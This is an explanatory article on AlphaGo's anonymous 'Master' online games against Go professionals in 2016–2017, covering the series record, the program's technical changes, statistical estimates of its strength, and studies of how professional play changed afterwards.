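# AlphaGo's anonymous "Master" games against professional Go players, 2016–2017

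## What happened between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017?

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an unknown player won 60 online games against professional Go players and lost none. The account was called Magister on its first day and Master after that. Its moves came from a new version of AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence company in London. DeepMind did not tell the public until the last evening. Go players now also call that version of the program Master.

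### The game, the grades and the clock

Go began in ancient China. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. Black goes first, so White receives a few points in compensation, normally including a half point to prevent ties. Many games end before the count because a player who sees no way to win resigns.

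Professionals hold grades called dan, from 1 dan for a newcomer to 9 dan at the top. Players earn these grades through past results, so a gifted teenager can be much stronger than their grade suggests. No professional who played Master took handicap stones, the extra stones a much weaker player may place on the board before play begins. The number of handicap stones needed to make a game even is the usual measure of the gap between two players.

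Online games are mostly quick. Once a player's main time runs out, overtime begins, known by its Japanese name, byo-yomi. The usual setting in the first half of the series was three 20-second periods of byo-yomi. A player who moves within 20 seconds keeps the period, a slower move uses it up, and a player who loses the third period loses the game. China Daily's *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed* (2017) wrongly reported that each side had to make at least three moves every 20 seconds.

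AlphaGo was already famous. In Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, it had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee was a Korean 9 dan with 14 world titles, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026). He won the fourth game, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that commentators singled out his brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo's mistake directly after it. After the match, the Korea Baduk Association, which governs Go in South Korea, gave the program an honorary 9 dan, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

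Ke Jie, the young Chinese player at the top of the world ranking, wrote that month on the social network Weibo, "Even if AlphaGo can defeat Lee Sedol, it can't beat me," according to the translation in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Secretively Won More Than 50 Straight Games*. He later agreed to a match with no date set, but he and AlphaGo had not played in public by the end of the year.

### Seven days on two servers

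Magister appeared on Tygem, a Korean Go server, on 29 December. According to American Go E-Journal's *Redmond launches new AlphaGo video commentary series* (2020), its first opponent was Pan Tingyu, a 15-year-old 1 dan who had finished first in the 2015 Chinese professional qualification tournament. Pan resigned after 146 moves. Nine more games followed that evening, all against players between 1 and 6 dan. CWI's *AlphaGo*, a Dutch research institute's online catalogue of the program's games, puts the first game at 19:01 and the tenth at 00:08, which is why some lists date game 10 to the 29th and others to the 30th.

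The account began playing on 29 December and took the name Master on 30 December, which explains a disagreement about when the series began. *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (Dou, 2017) gave the date of the name change as the first appearance.

That afternoon Park Junghwan, South Korea's leading player, became the first 9 dan to play against the account, and he lost game 15 on time. Ke Jie lost twice in a row, by 5.5 points and then by resignation, and Park lost a second game. On New Year's Eve Park lost two more, one of them by half a point. Mi Yuting, a Chinese world champion, also lost by half a point that evening, in the longest game of the series at 311 moves.

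Several of these players were also competing in the Limin Cup. According to Go4Go, a database of professional games, Ke Jie, Mi Yuting and Fan Tingyu all won first-round games on 31 December, the day Mi and Fan lost to Master. On 4 January, Shin Jinseo, a Korean 6 dan, lost the cup final to Mi and a game to Master.

After 30 games on Tygem, a Korean server, the account moved to FoxGo, a Chinese server, and played one game there late on 1 January. Quartz wrongly called both servers Chinese. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) identified the servers correctly but said the winning streak had reached 41 by the end of the year. The streak was at 30 then and reached 41 on 2 January.

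| Date | Server | Games | Games against 9 dan players | Among the opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Tygem | 1–10 | 0 | Pan Tingyu, Yu Zhiying, Meng Tailing (twice) |
| 30 December | Tygem | 11–20 | 4 | Park Junghwan (twice), Ke Jie (twice) |
| 31 December | Tygem | 21–30 | 7 | Chen Yaoye (twice), Park Junghwan (twice), Mi Yuting |
| 1 January | FoxGo | 31 | 1 | Li Qincheng |
| 2 January | FoxGo | 32–41 | 8 | Gu Li (twice), Iyama Yuta |
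| 3 January | FoxGo | 42–50 | 5 | Shi Yue, Park Junghwan, Ke Jie |
| 4 January | FoxGo | 51–60 | 8 | Zhou Junxun, Nie Weiping, Chen Yaoye, Gu Li |

Master thus normally played ten games a day, except on New Year's Day. A member of the Go forum Life in 19x19, writing that week in the thread *Who's playing in Tygem?*, put its playing hours at 10 in the morning to 10 at night, Chinese time. The games quickly drew spectators, and more than 4,000 people watched the one against Iyama Yuta, Japan's best player, on 2 January, according to the same thread.

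Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan and former world champion, lost two games to Master that day. *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, Scientific American's reprint of a Nature report, records that after losing he offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could beat Master, but nobody won the reward.

By the morning of 4 January, the Chinese news site Sina was ready to broadcast the games live. Zhou Junxun (also spelled Chou Chun-hsun), a Taiwanese 9 dan, went first and tried mirror Go, an old strategy in which a player copies each move on the diagonally opposite point across the centre and leaves the opponent to break the symmetry. He resigned after 118 moves. According to Dou, Zhou said afterwards that Master's superb opening had defeated the plan.

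Chen Yaoye came next, and his computer lost its connection after only a few moves. The server recorded the abandoned game as a draw, and some spectators joked that Chen had ended the winning streak by accident. Several press reports mention this tie. GeekWire wrote that AlphaGo had won all but one of more than 50 games, which could lead readers to count the tie among the 60 numbered games. All 60 of those were finished and had a winner, so Quartz correctly reported 60 wins, no losses and one tie, making 61 games started. People still give the record as 60–0 because a dropped connection after a few moves is no evidence of either player's strength, and because Chen played again that afternoon and lost by 1.5 points after 267 moves.

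### Counting the games

Master won 45 of the 60 games by resignation, 14 on points and one on time. It played White in 31 games and Black in 29. Its winning margins on points ranged from half a point, against Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting, to 7.5 points, against Nie Weiping. These margins are a poor guide to how close the games were, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, not the size of the win.

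Master played 44 different opponents. Seven of them played more than once: Park Junghwan played five games, Meng Tailing four, Ke Jie, Gu Li, Chen Yaoye and Lian Xiao three each, and Fan Tingyu two. Half of the opponents held 9 dan, and those 22 players accounted for 33 of the 60 games. The field grew stronger as the week went on, with 9 dan players in 11 of the 30 games on Tygem and then 22 of the 30 on FoxGo.

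The figure of 44 opponents, unlike the game results, depends on identifying the player behind each screen name. CWI warns that a few of its names are guesses. For one early game it lists Liu Yuhang, while another list has the Korean professional Ryu Suhang, but the total is the same either way. Forum members at first thought the opponent in game 23 was Kim Jiseok, who certainly played game 41. If so, the total would be 43. But CWI and Go4Go both give game 23 to a different Korean, Kim Junghyun, so 44 is the better count.

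All the games were fast. Players had 20-second periods in 28 games and 30-second periods in 31, and most of the FoxGo games also began with one minute of main time. In the remaining game, game 54, Master's side offered Nie Weiping, a revered veteran of Chinese Go, one minute per move because of his age. Nie, who was 64, lost after 254 moves. One forum member observed that Master made its moves on Tygem after 7 or 8 seconds. Rémi Coulom, a French developer of Go programs, told Nature that such speeds favour the computer, though he expected the results to correlate strongly with those of slow tournament games.

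In those few seconds, a human operator also had to read AlphaGo's choice and enter it on the server. The operator entered the wrong move twice. In a 20 January post preserved on Life in 19x19, Aja Huang, a lead programmer of AlphaGo, disclosed both errors because so many people were studying the games. In game 9, against Meng Tailing, AlphaGo had recommended capturing some stones, but the operator played elsewhere. Meng had already puzzled over that move in his review of the game because it did not fit with the one before. The second error was in game 39, against Iyama. Ohashi Hirofumi, a Japanese 6 dan, thought the move was good and asked Huang whether it had been AlphaGo's second or third choice. Huang replied that it was a misclick.

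Master won both games anyway, one by 4.5 points and the other by resignation. It made roughly 5,600 moves in the series, based on the move counts in the game list, so two errors hardly affect the record, but they matter to anyone replaying those two games to understand why AlphaGo chose its moves.

### "I'm Dr. Huang of AlphaGo"

Zhou Ruiyang, another Chinese world champion, resigned game 59 on the evening of 4 January. Before the next game began, Master posted a line of Chinese in the server's chat. A member of the Life in 19x19 forum ran it through a translation program and got "I'm Dr. Huang of AlphaGo." In China Daily's version, Huang gave his full name. Viewers of the Lee Sedol match knew him as the person who sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. Not everyone considered the message conclusive, and one forum member wondered whether a person might be playing with a program's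 help.

Gu Li then played the sixtieth game and lost by 2.5 points after 235 moves.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, officially confirmed that Master was AlphaGo in a statement on Twitter. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) places the statement on a Thursday, but 4 January 2017 was a Wednesday. The tweet's serial number corresponds to 15:00 UTC, or 23:00 in China. CWI lists the last game as starting at 22:33, apparently in Chinese time, so Gu Li may still have been playing when Hassabis posted.

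GeekWire and American Go E-Journal between them reproduce Hassabis's statement. He wrote that the team had been working hard to improve AlphaGo, and over the past few days had played "some unofficial online games at fast time controls with our new prototype version" in order "to check that it's working as well as we hoped". He named the accounts, Magister(P) and Master(P), and the two servers, and thanked everyone who had played against them or enjoyed watching. He said the team was excited by the results and by what it and the Go community could learn from some of the new version's "innovative and successful moves". He quoted a post by Gu Li: "Together, humans and AI will soon uncover the deeper mysteries of Go." He added that the unofficial testing was now complete and that DeepMind looked forward to official, full-length games later in the year, in collaboration with Go organisations and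 experts.

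## How much stronger was the program than the one that beat Lee Sedol?

DeepMind rated Master 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. With that gap, Master should win about 998 of every 1,000 games between the two. The ratings come mostly from games between programs. Master's 60 online wins are separate evidence of its strength against people, and they suggest it would win at least about 95% of fast games against a similar field of professionals.

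### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Programs for games like chess have long had two parts, as Aske Plaat explains in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2020). A search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation scores each position. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 100 million positions a second. AlphaGo Lee searched about 100,000, according to Andy Okun's report on a May 2017 talk in Wuzhen, China, by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher.

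AlphaGo can do with so few because neural networks steer the search. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, and training tunes these until the outputs fit a set of examples. AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and gives every possible move a probability. Its value network takes the same position and estimates who will win. The search then combines them:

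1. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The policy network gives each possible next move there a probability, and the value network estimates the winner.
3. The program adds this estimate to the running average of every move on the path that led there.
4. It goes back to the current position and repeats the process. When its time is up, it plays the move that it has tried most often.

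"Promising" has an exact meaning in step 1. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their 2017 Nature paper, give each move the score

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P the policy network's probability for it, N the number of times the search has tried it, T the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had little attention. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries, 90 of them on a move with a probability of 40% and 10 on a move with a probability of 10%. The bonuses are then 0.04 and 0.09, so the neglected move comes next unless its results so far are clearly worse. As the tries add up, the bonuses shrink and the results count for more.

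The value network learned from games scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. AlphaGo therefore chooses a move that wins by half a point in 99% of cases over one that wins by 20 points in 95%. Once ahead, it will give up points to reduce risk. An opponent who lost by half a point might still have lost after playing slightly better near the end, because Master could have stopped giving points away.

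### What changed in Master

AlphaGo Lee's policy network first learned to predict the moves of skilled human players and then improved through self-play. Its value network learned from the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. Master relied much more on self-play, using the results of its own move search to train its networks.

The policy network's probabilities are a first guess, which a search improves by looking at what happens next. To train Master, DeepMind had the program play games against itself with the full search, then trained the network to reproduce the search's choices without searching and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, which gave better examples for the round after that. *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, a Life in 19x19 forum thread where pookpooi reposted notes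 from Silver's talk, describes many such rounds and a training time of weeks, compared with months for AlphaGo Lee.

Master also had a new network design. AlphaGo Lee used two separate networks with 12 layers each. According to the Nature paper, Master had the same design as its successor AlphaGo Zero, a single, much deeper network with two outputs and with shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and tested them in play at five seconds a move. The deeper design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. Together these gains are as large as the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. The networks in this test learned from AlphaGo Zero's games, so the gains may not carry over exactly to Master, but they make it unlikely that better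 training games explain all of its improvement.

Master also needed far less hardware. The table gives the chips and ratings for four versions. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Best-known result | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs, many machines | 3,144 |
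| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs, many machines | 3,739 |
| Master | Won 60 online games, December 2016 to January 2017 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11, published October 2017 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5,185 |

Okun reported from Silver's talk that Master ran on a single TPU, but the paper lists four. Silver also said that Master used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation, which fits four chips better, since four is a twelfth of the 48 that AlphaGo Lee used.

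The sources also disagree about whether Master learned from human games. Okun reports that it trained "entirely" on games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had played against themselves. In the paper, Silver and colleagues write that Master's training started from human games and that it kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features, which are programmer-designed descriptions of the position. The paper is the better source because it compares the versions in detail and Silver is one of its lead authors. Master therefore did not learn Go from nothing, and AlphaGo Zero was the first version to do so.

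### From ratings to win rates

On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). For d = 1,119 this is 99.8%, or about one loss in 630 games. The formula printed in the Nature paper has e in place of 10, which would give only 94%. This seems to be a slip, because the paper also equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, which roughly matches the formula with 10 but not the one with e.

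The ratings come from a tournament between the versions at five seconds a move, so they measure strength in fast games, much like the ones Master played online. Silver and colleagues also included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between related programs are too high. These results tie the ratings only loosely to human strength, since AlphaGo Lee's four wins in five games are compatible with a true win rate against Lee of anything from 28% to 99%.

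The online series offers much more evidence of Master's strength against people. If Master won each game with probability p, independently of the others, it would win 60 in a row with probability p^60, which falls below 5% once p is less than 0.951. So with 95% confidence, Master's win rate was at least about 95%, which corresponds to a lead of at least about 515 Elo points over its average opponent. The lead could be much larger, because a perfect record over 60 games is also consistent with a win rate of 99.9%.

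The games varied in difficulty, since the opponents ranged from a 15-year-old 1 dan to Ke Jie. The floor still holds for the average win rate, because for any given average, an unbroken streak is most likely when all games are equally hard. But it is a weaker guide to how Master would do against the best players. The 33 games against 9 dan players alone support a win rate of at least 91%, or about 410 points. Ke Jie's three losses alone show only that Master would beat him at least 37% of the time.

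The games were also not fully independent. Seven players faced Master more than once, and a player who has no answer to its style in one game may have none in the next. Counting only one game for each of the 44 opponents lowers the floor to 93%, or about 460 points. No such calculation can show that an unbeaten program has no weaknesses. Researchers later beat superhuman Go programs, including the open-source KataGo, with unusual play that exploited their blind spots.

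The proof that Master was stronger than AlphaGo Lee comes from games between the two versions. Going from 4–1 to 60–0 against humans doesn't prove it by itself. A player who wins four games in five would win 60 in a row only about once in 650,000 attempts, but AlphaGo Lee's true win rate could have been well above 80%. It also played long games against one of the best players in the world, while Master played fast games against a mixed field, so AlphaGo Lee might have gone unbeaten online too.

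### Was the jump sudden?

The improvement looked sudden to the public. Plaat recalls that Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and that experts in 2016 thought top professional play was at least ten years away. Then AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, losing one game, and nine months later an unknown account was beating everyone it played.

DeepMind's ratings show a steadier climb. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, or 119 a month, and 1,119 points in the nine and a half months from the Lee Sedol match to the first online game, or 118 a month. Measured in handicap stones, progress slowed. Silver said in Wuzhen that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, so the program gained three stones in the first five months and another three in the next nine and a half.

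The near-perfect match between 119 and 118 is partly luck. Three ratings can't show how the program's strength changed between them. Most of the 1,119-point gain may have come in a few weeks, when DeepMind switched to the new network design and training method. The dates are those of public games, and each version may have been ready earlier. The hardware also changed from one version to the next. Master used a twelfth of AlphaGo Lee's chips, so the ratings understate how much the software improved.

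Progress per month also depends on how long the researchers took to find better methods. Once they had the method, training could be very fast. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. The ratings rule out a sudden leap in the last days of December after no progress since Seoul. The improvement looked sudden to outsiders because DeepMind showed nothing comparable in between.

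### Would Master have won slow games?

Rémi Coulom objected that fast games favour the computer, though he expected the results to carry over to slow ones. A person with 20 seconds to move can't check a difficult sequence properly, while AlphaGo plays very well even after a short search.

Ke Jie tested AlphaGo in three long games in Wuzhen in May 2017. He lost the first by half a point and resigned the other two. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis tweeted that, by AlphaGo's evaluation, Ke was playing perfectly, but Ke later fell behind. He resigned the third game with about half an hour left on his clock, so he was not short of time.

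In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a blog post on the successor program, Silver and Hassabis use the name Master for the version that beat Ke. But pookpooi noted that Silver's talk had left open whether the program had improved since January. If the January version and the one that beat Ke were equally strong, Ke's combined record against Master was 0–6, which raises the lower bound on Master's win rate against him from 37% to 61%. That bound is still low for such a one-sided record because six games are too few to prove much.

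Games between programs also suggest that the five-second ratings hold up at a slower pace. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games. Silver and colleagues found that Zero won 89 of 100 with two hours per player. Programs may benefit from extra time differently than people do, so the three games in Wuzhen remain the best evidence on Coulom's guess that the results would carry over, and they support it.

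### Three stones between programs

Silver warned in the talk that handicaps between programs do not convert directly into handicaps for people. The three-stone gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee therefore does not mean that Lee Sedol would have needed three or more stones against Master, even though AlphaGo Lee had beaten him in even games.

Professionals in Wuzhen suggested to Okun that AlphaGo makes poor use of a three-stone head start because it plays slackly when it is ahead. It gives away points to be safe, and a stronger opponent can use every one of them. A human who received the same stones might defend the lead better, in which case three stones overstates the gap that a person would face.

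In these figures, a stone doesn't equal a fixed number of rating points. The three stones between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee corresponded to 595 points, or about 200 a stone, while the three between AlphaGo Lee and Master corresponded to 1,119, or about 370 a stone. pookpooi pointed out that on KGS, a Go server, a stone equaled about 230 points for strong amateurs. At that rate, three stones would have put Master near 4,400 rather than 4,858. A stone may be worth more to stronger players because they use it more efficiently.

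### Shin Jinseo against KataGo, July 2026

The best recent measure of the gap between people and programs is a three-game series that Shin Jinseo played against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. Shin, who lost game 57 to Master as a 6 dan, is now a 9 dan and the world's top-ranked player. He received two handicap stones in every game and won the series 2–1.

Shin also had much more time. Yangcheng Evening News (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper, reports that he had five hours per game plus 30-second byo-yomi, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the description of an online course about the match, says these terms were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. But Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site citing South Korea's Yonhap agency, reports that many in the Go world thought even one win for Shin would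 be a success, and that KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals who took two stones.

Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reports. Two days later he won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. He opened that game with a long corner sequence called Mi's flying dagger, which settles a large part of the board early and leaves the program less room to catch up. Financial News (2026) reports that he had prepared his strategy for more than a month, but he said afterwards that he had thought he was losing in the middle of the game. On 21 July he avoided large fights and won the deciding game by 11.5 points.

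Estimates of the two-stone handicap's value range from about 17 to 18.5 points, and Guancha puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%. He had the same two stones in the game he lost. The 99% figure makes sense if both sides play equally well from then on, but it is a poor guide to how a human will do when protecting the lead for 200 moves against a stronger opponent. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, which makes the result sound like a win on even terms.

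Lee Sedol has done worse with the same handicap. In March 2026 he said he had not played an even game against AI since retiring and had lost despite a two-stone handicap, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

None of this measures Master's strength directly, since KataGo and Master never played each other. As early as 2020, KataGo's developer thought KataGo was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, which had beaten Master 89–11. If that is right, Shin, the best human player of 2026, could compete with a program stronger than Master when given two stones and a large time advantage. Shin had also studied with such programs for nearly ten years, which none of Master's opponents in January 2017 had done.

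## How did the players react, and what did they learn from the games?

Reactions ranged from despair to excitement among the professionals who lost to Master, and within months some of them were copying its moves. Professional play improved in the following years, but players also gained strong programs of their own to study with. No research has separated the effect of Master's 60 games from that of those programs.

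### From shock to study

Ke Jie's reaction is the best known. After losing, he wrote on Weibo that people had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, only for computers to show that "humans are completely wrong". He added that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". HPCwire, a computing news site, reprinted both remarks from the Wall Street Journal.

On 4 January, shortly after Master's identity came out, his tone changed. Quartz reports that he still had "one last move", which he had prepared for a week and would have used if he had not been in hospital. That preparation suggests he did not think resistance was pointless. He had gone to hospital for the first time in his life after his third loss, but he did not say why, so it is only a guess that the defeats made him ill.

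Morris (2017), in *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*, reports that Ali Jabarin, an Israeli professional, ran into Ke after a defeat and found him "a bit shocked" and repeating "it's too strong". The World of Chinese, an English-language magazine, later reported that Jabarin said "it's too strong" to Ke. Morris's version is more reliable because it quotes Jabarin and appeared within days of the games.

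Gu Li was shaken but hopeful. In a post that Morris quotes, he wrote that AlphaGo had overturned the judgment of Go players, and asked what you do when you find that all your earlier choices were wrong: "will you keep going along the wrong path or reject yourself?" He also wrote the line about humans and AI uncovering the deeper mysteries of Go together, which Hassabis quoted in his announcement. Hassabis had good reason to pick the hopeful remark, since he was presenting a success.

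On 3 January, the day before he lost to Master, Nie Weiping published an article with a headline about Master overturning Go tradition. By 19 January he had written that Lee Changho, the dominant player of the 1990s, was studying the "AlphaGo style".

South Korea's national team reviewed the 60 games, and Sina published its analysis in late January and early February. The headlines called AlphaGo very strong but not "perfect" and said that Iyama Yuta had come closest to a chance of winning. In his game, game 39, the operator entered a wrong move, which may have contributed to that chance. The Korean team had no program as strong as AlphaGo to check its conclusions, and some moves it considered mistakes may have been good ones that it did not understand.

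### Moves that teachers had forbidden

Many games of Go begin with a stone on a 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The stone helps its owner along the sides and towards the centre, but it leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point underneath it and usually survive there.

Players had known about this corner invasion for generations, but they thought that early in the game it helped the opponent more than the invader. The invader gets a small, safe territory in the corner, perhaps ten points, while the opponent builds a wall of stones around it. On a nearly empty board, that wall can help the opponent claim territory or attack in several directions. Players therefore waited to invade until nearby stones had reduced the wall's value.

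In game 23, Master invaded at the 3-3 point very early against Kim Junghyun. According to The World of Chinese, the Chinese professional Xu Ying told the audience at a later AlphaGo match that teachers never let children play there so early. Yang Rong, a retired player who had captained Ke Jie's team, said that he and others had tried moves like AlphaGo's when they were young and that their teachers had scolded them. So the move and the idea that it might work were not new, but no unbeaten player had used it before.

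AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves, so any explanation is a reconstruction by human players. The usual explanation is that the invader's corner territory is certain, while the opponent's wall is worth only what it later helps to gain. In the old sequence, the invader also made a small exchange on the second line that secured the corner but let the opponent repair the wall. AlphaGo often left out this exchange, so the wall kept weak points that made it less useful and that AlphaGo could attack later.

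In game 24, against Park Junghwan, Master placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which Go players call the line of defeat. Each stone there secures only about one point, while the opponent gets a row of stones on the third line, facing the centre. The trade can still be good if other stones on the board leave that row with little to surround. Master won by resignation, so the six stones did not ruin its game, but a much stronger player can win even after a bad exchange.

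Players also widely praised Master's 36th move in game 30, against Tang Weixing. Such praise calls for some caution, because Ohashi Hirofumi also admired a move in game 39 that was the operator's misclick. Once players believed Master was stronger than they were, they looked for deep reasons behind whatever it played.

### Ke Jie tries the 3-3 point against AlphaGo

On 23 May 2017, Ke Jie used the 3-3 point himself in the first game of his match against AlphaGo in Wuzhen. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes him playing there with just three stones on the board. The World of Chinese reports that the audience gasped at a 3-3 move on move seven. Both accounts can be right, since a player can take an empty corner at its 3-3 point and then invade another corner at its own 3-3 point.

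Only the invasion broke with old teaching. The player Go Seigen had already opened at the 3-3 point in an empty corner in a famous 1933 game. Beheim (2025) uses that game as an example in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

Ke said that he had deliberately imitated AlphaGo to see how it would handle its own strategy, so the opening doesn't prove that he thought the move was best. He lost by half a point. AlphaGo's 54th move surprised him. He said it would never occur in a game between humans, though he later decided that it was good.

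Ke Jie's opinion of AlphaGo had changed a great deal since his boast of March 2016. After the first game, he said it had played more like a human the year before but now played "like a god of Go", according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). After the second game, he said he had once thought he knew 50% of the truth of Go but now put the figure at 2%.

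Players also used the new moves against each other. The World of Chinese reports that soon after the match, Ke beat a South Korean opponent in the LG Cup, an international tournament where AlphaGo's moves were common. He wrote afterwards that he felt relaxed and happy playing against humans.

### Did professionals play better afterwards?

Hassabis and Silver wrote in May 2017 that the Master games had influenced many leading professionals, including Ke. Ke's opening and the LG Cup support the claim that the games influenced which moves players chose. Researchers have since used millions of moves to test whether players also played better.

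*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If the chance was 50% after KataGo's move and 47% after the human's, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

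The scores had changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016–2017. The researchers also marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence not previously in their database. These novel moves began to come earlier, and their quality improved by an average of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for other moves. Before AI, novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards the difference was only about 0.1.

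Memorising the computer's moves can't fully explain the gains. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how entangled positions were. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas, added stones at random, and used KataGo to estimate which parts of the board changed together. Their measure, which they call tension, is high when one move can affect many groups and areas at once.

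They applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 from each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. A straight upward line accounts for 64% of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002).

This is good evidence of a long-term change but weaker evidence that AI caused it. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around that time, but these were far weaker than professionals, who had little to learn from them. The straight line also describes a gradual trend over 47 years, so its good fit doesn't show whether there was a jump in 2016. Higher tension also doesn't always mean better play, since beginners' games had the highest tension of any human group.

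### New moves, then the same moves

Professionals also began to play more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in a corner, using a database of 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. A sequence that had almost never appeared before AI became the most popular, and its share rose to 18.7%. The four most common sequences together made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%. The strongest players converged the most.

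Beheim found a much smaller effect in the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of these opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. The main families of openings stayed the same.

The two results are consistent because players still put their first stones in much the same places but handle the fight in the corner differently. An early 3-3 invasion is played under a stone the opponent already has in the corner. White could invade as early as the second move, but players almost always wait longer, so a study of the first two moves will miss nearly all such invasions.

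### Which games, or which programs?

Master's games were one of several things that professionals could learn from in less than two years:

| Date | What players could study |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol |
| January 2017 | Master's 60 games |
| February 2017 | Leela, a public program updated with methods like AlphaGo's |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo's games in Wuzhen and the first of 50 games it had played against itself |
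| October 2017 | Leela Zero, a stronger public program |
| December 2017 | A DeepMind teaching tool that used Master to evaluate openings |

Shin and colleagues treat the events of 2016 and 2017 as a single turning point, and the other study's peak in tension, from 2016 to 2019, covers everything in the table. So neither study can show what Master's games contributed.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used a more exact date, the release of Leela's update in February 2017. They used Leela Zero to evaluate 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the release, the average move in the first 30 of a game had lowered a player's winning chances by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. After it, that loss shrank by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. Each player makes 15 of those 30 moves, so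 the improvement adds up to roughly 11 points over the opening.

The researchers attribute the improvement to public programs, and it kept growing from quarter to quarter, as it would if players were practising with them. But Master had finished its games only weeks before their release, so an improvement that began in February 2017 could have come from either Master's games or the programs.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) comes closest to separating the effect of Master's games from that of later Go programs. It analysed 1.3 million moves by 357 South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Move quality changed little between the Lee Sedol match and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, then improved markedly in the first 50 moves of a game. Korean players had Master's games for more than nine months before that release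 without playing noticeably better.

The proposed explanation is that a game record shows only the moves AlphaGo played. With a program at home, a player can try a different move, see how the program answers and learn how much each choice changes the chance of winning. Korean professionals who lacked access to such programs during military service did not improve, which supports this explanation, although they may also have had less time to train.

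The two studies disagree about when the improvement began. This may be partly because one covers professionals from many countries and the other only Koreans, and they count different numbers of opening moves. The Korean result suggests that Master's games did little on their own to make professionals stronger. The games may still have changed which moves professionals tried, since a player can copy an early 3-3 invasion without knowing how to follow it up.

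To isolate Master's influence on style, researchers could count early 3-3 invasions in professional games played between 4 January 2017 and Leela's February update. That period includes only a few weeks of tournament play, probably too little to detect anything but a large change.

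## Who knew, and should the opponents have been told?

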